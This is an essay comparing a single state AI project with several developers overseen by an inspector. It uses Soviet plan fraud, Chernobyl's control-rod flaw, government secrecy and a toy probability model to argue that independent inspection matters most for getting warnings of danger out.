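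*Pripiski (plan fraud)* (Harrison, 2016) explains why Soviet customers often did not complain about missing goods. If a steelworks reported 100 tons and delivered 70, the buyer was 30 tons short and had a reason to expose the fraud. But the buyer depended on the same steelworks next year and feared worse treatment, so managers could often persuade buyers to sign for goods that had not arrived. Harrison adds that accounting fraud occurs wherever managers report to separate owners, including in market economies. The abstract of *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) describes Soviet false accounting as apparently widespread in some branches and periods, so Riazan was extreme but not unique.

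Government departments that relied on a single AI project could be in the steel buyer's position. They would have no other supplier, and they might lose access to the next model if they complained.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the *dictator's dilemma*, which Wintrobe (2001) describes as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has. People who fear a ruler praise him whether or not they support him, so his power to punish makes their praise uninformative. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012) cites the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and entered musical contests while he ruled.

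Reasoning similar to Wintrobe's about loyalty applies to reports about a reactor or an AI model. Suppose an engineer who reports a failure suffers a penalty of 10, while one who hides it has a 25% chance of discovery and a penalty of 30 if discovered. The expected penalty for hiding it is 7.5, so the engineer stays silent. If the director doubles both penalties, the penalty for reporting rises to 20 and the expected penalty for hiding rises to 15, so the engineer still stays silent. The director has to punish honest reports less, punish concealment much more, or find another way to learn about failures.

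China's Great Leap Forward shows how much harm this can do. In 1958 local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced a grain crop of 375 million tons, which it later revised to about 200 million. The government took grain from the countryside as if the early reports were true. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao Zedong, who removed Peng from office and began purging other critics. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model in which such errors are self-reinforcing. In the model, repression raises the stakes for the ruler, so he values loyalty more than competence, and bad decisions become more likely.

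*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether ignorance makes a dictator less secure, since heavy repression can leave the opposition as unsure of his popularity as he is. The opposition's uncertainty may help him keep power, but a technical fault can cause an accident whether or not anyone knows about it.

Fear only partly explains the fraud in Riazan. Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader put as much pressure on subordinates to deliver meat. Officials in Kirov cheated much less, which Gorlizki attributes to weaker personal ties. In Riazan, Larionov had worked with his main accomplices for years, and they trusted one another enough to lie together. A secret AI project could create such ties, because its staff would work closely for years and could not discuss their doubts with outsiders.

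### The control rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had a flaw that Soviet engineers had already found. Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. In this design, each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. If a rod was fully raised when operators ordered an emergency shutdown, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there.

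Engineers measured the effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that the chief designer told the other plants about the effect and promised to correct it, so the finding was not simply suppressed. But he did not make the changes, and the plants did not adopt the operating limits he recommended. Many people apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

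A 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad pointed to some of the same weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused it. Production targets made matters worse. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the Chernobyl reactor started up before the end of 1983 to meet an energy production deadline, and its builders skipped some of the tests.

The state was less open with foreigners. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts mostly blamed the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that month that they had conceded some design faults, but they did not reveal the problem with the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible. Some analysts elsewhere had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet figures and began looking for another cause.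 Western analysts were apparently the first to publicly suggest the rods as a cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

Outsiders could find the flaw because they had their own reactor physicists and enough published data to check the official account. If only one project in the world were allowed to build the most powerful AI, fewer people outside it would have the skill or equipment to do the same.

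### Secrecy in democracies

Soviet officials faced no free press, independent courts or competitive elections, so supporters of a state-run AI project have good reason not to expect another Riazan in Washington. But democratic governments also hide embarrassing evidence. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. Under a 1947 memo, staff were to classify documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Companies also worry about public opinion and lawsuits, but they can't make it a crime to reveal the evidence. Most of the patients' names became public only in 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome traced them.

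The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography are a current test of central control, because the government now shares control over what the public learns. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the algorithms. The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that this guidance does not indicate that anyone has broken them.

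Other governments seem to depend on the NSA for this information. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made it and why the details were secret. Anthropic and OpenAI answered the first question themselves two days later.

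Even justified secrecy has drawbacks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that the web's two main kinds of encryption were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that organizations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

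The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American communications and breaks other people's. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use. He offers no evidence that it did, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information can say. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023 but did not reveal how many it kept secret.

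### Inspectors with a right to look

Some central bodies have a much better record. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not run airlines or control air traffic. It can demand evidence, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the board reported that aircraft there had come dangerously close to each other 15,214 times in just over three years, according to data already held by the FAA, which runs air traffic control.

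Drug regulators can demand evidence before anyone is hurt. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the company's safety evidence was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. But a regulator can have evidence that the public doesn't see, as the FDA did with the unpublished antidepressant trials.

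The IAEA's nuclear inspectors work with governments that may want to deceive them. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were inspecting its declared nuclear material. Their right of access had been too narrow, and the agency later asked countries to also accept inspections of undeclared sites.

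These bodies succeeded when they could get evidence without relying on the operator's goodwill and had no production target to protect. Chernobyl's regulator lacked that independence and could not enforce its rules, according to the IAEA. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

Government AI institutes so far have only some of these features. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its test results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It has since disclosed that models it was testing had affected real organizations, which shows that a government body can be open about its own failures. But it is not a regulator and relies on developers to give it access, so it may hesitate to publish something that would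 end their cooperation. Its US counterpart published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. The evaluation was useful, but it is weak evidence of how the agency would treat bad news about an American state project.

### One inspector and several developers

Suppose the same danger exists in four developers' models, and each developer has a 50% chance of finding it and a 20% chance of disclosing it if found. A single project tests more thoroughly, so its chance of finding the danger is 80%. Its chance of disclosing the danger if found is 30%. A middle position would keep several developers and give an independent inspector access to all of them.

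An inspector reads the internal records. If any developer has found the danger, the inspector has a 60% chance of recognizing it there. An independent inspector then warns people 90% of the time, while one who answers to officials with a stake in AI's success does so only 30% of the time. With these invented figures, the chance that a warning gets out is:

| | No inspector | Inspector with a conflict of interest | Independent inspector |
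|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers | 34% | 45% | 66% |
| Single project | 24% | 34% | 54% |

The first figure, for example, is 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.2)⁴. Independent inspection matters more here than the number of developers, and a single project with an independent inspector reveals more than four developers without one. Supporters of a designed endgame could therefore accept this argument and propose an independent inspector for their project.

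Keeping that inspector independent would be difficult. One government, or one group of governments, would probably pay for both the project and its inspector. Most people who understood the technology would work for the project or hope to. The inspector would also have no other developer to compare the project with, whereas an inspector of several companies could find a fault at one and look for it in the others' records.

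Having four developers is an advantage only if they act separately. If they all ran the same tests and took the same legal advice, they would find and disclose the danger together or not at all. Without an inspector, the chance of a warning would then be 10%, lower than for the single project. The developers could also act alike when evidence would make customers distrust every AI model, since none of them would want to publish it.

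Inspection could also lead developers to search less for dangers. If each developer responded by cutting its chance of finding the danger from 50% to 25%, the chance of a warning under independent inspection would fall from 66% to 45%. The inspector would therefore need the power to run or order tests as well as read results.

A central inspector would need access to models that developers use only internally. Otherwise it could miss hidden work, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991. It would also need staff who could recognize an unfamiliar danger, and it would have to pay them salaries competitive with those at the companies they inspect.

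Finally, the inspector might stay silent, as any other official might. It could make its silence easier to notice, without helping an attacker, by publishing how many warnings it has received, how many it has passed to the people at risk, and how many it has held for longer than a fixed period.
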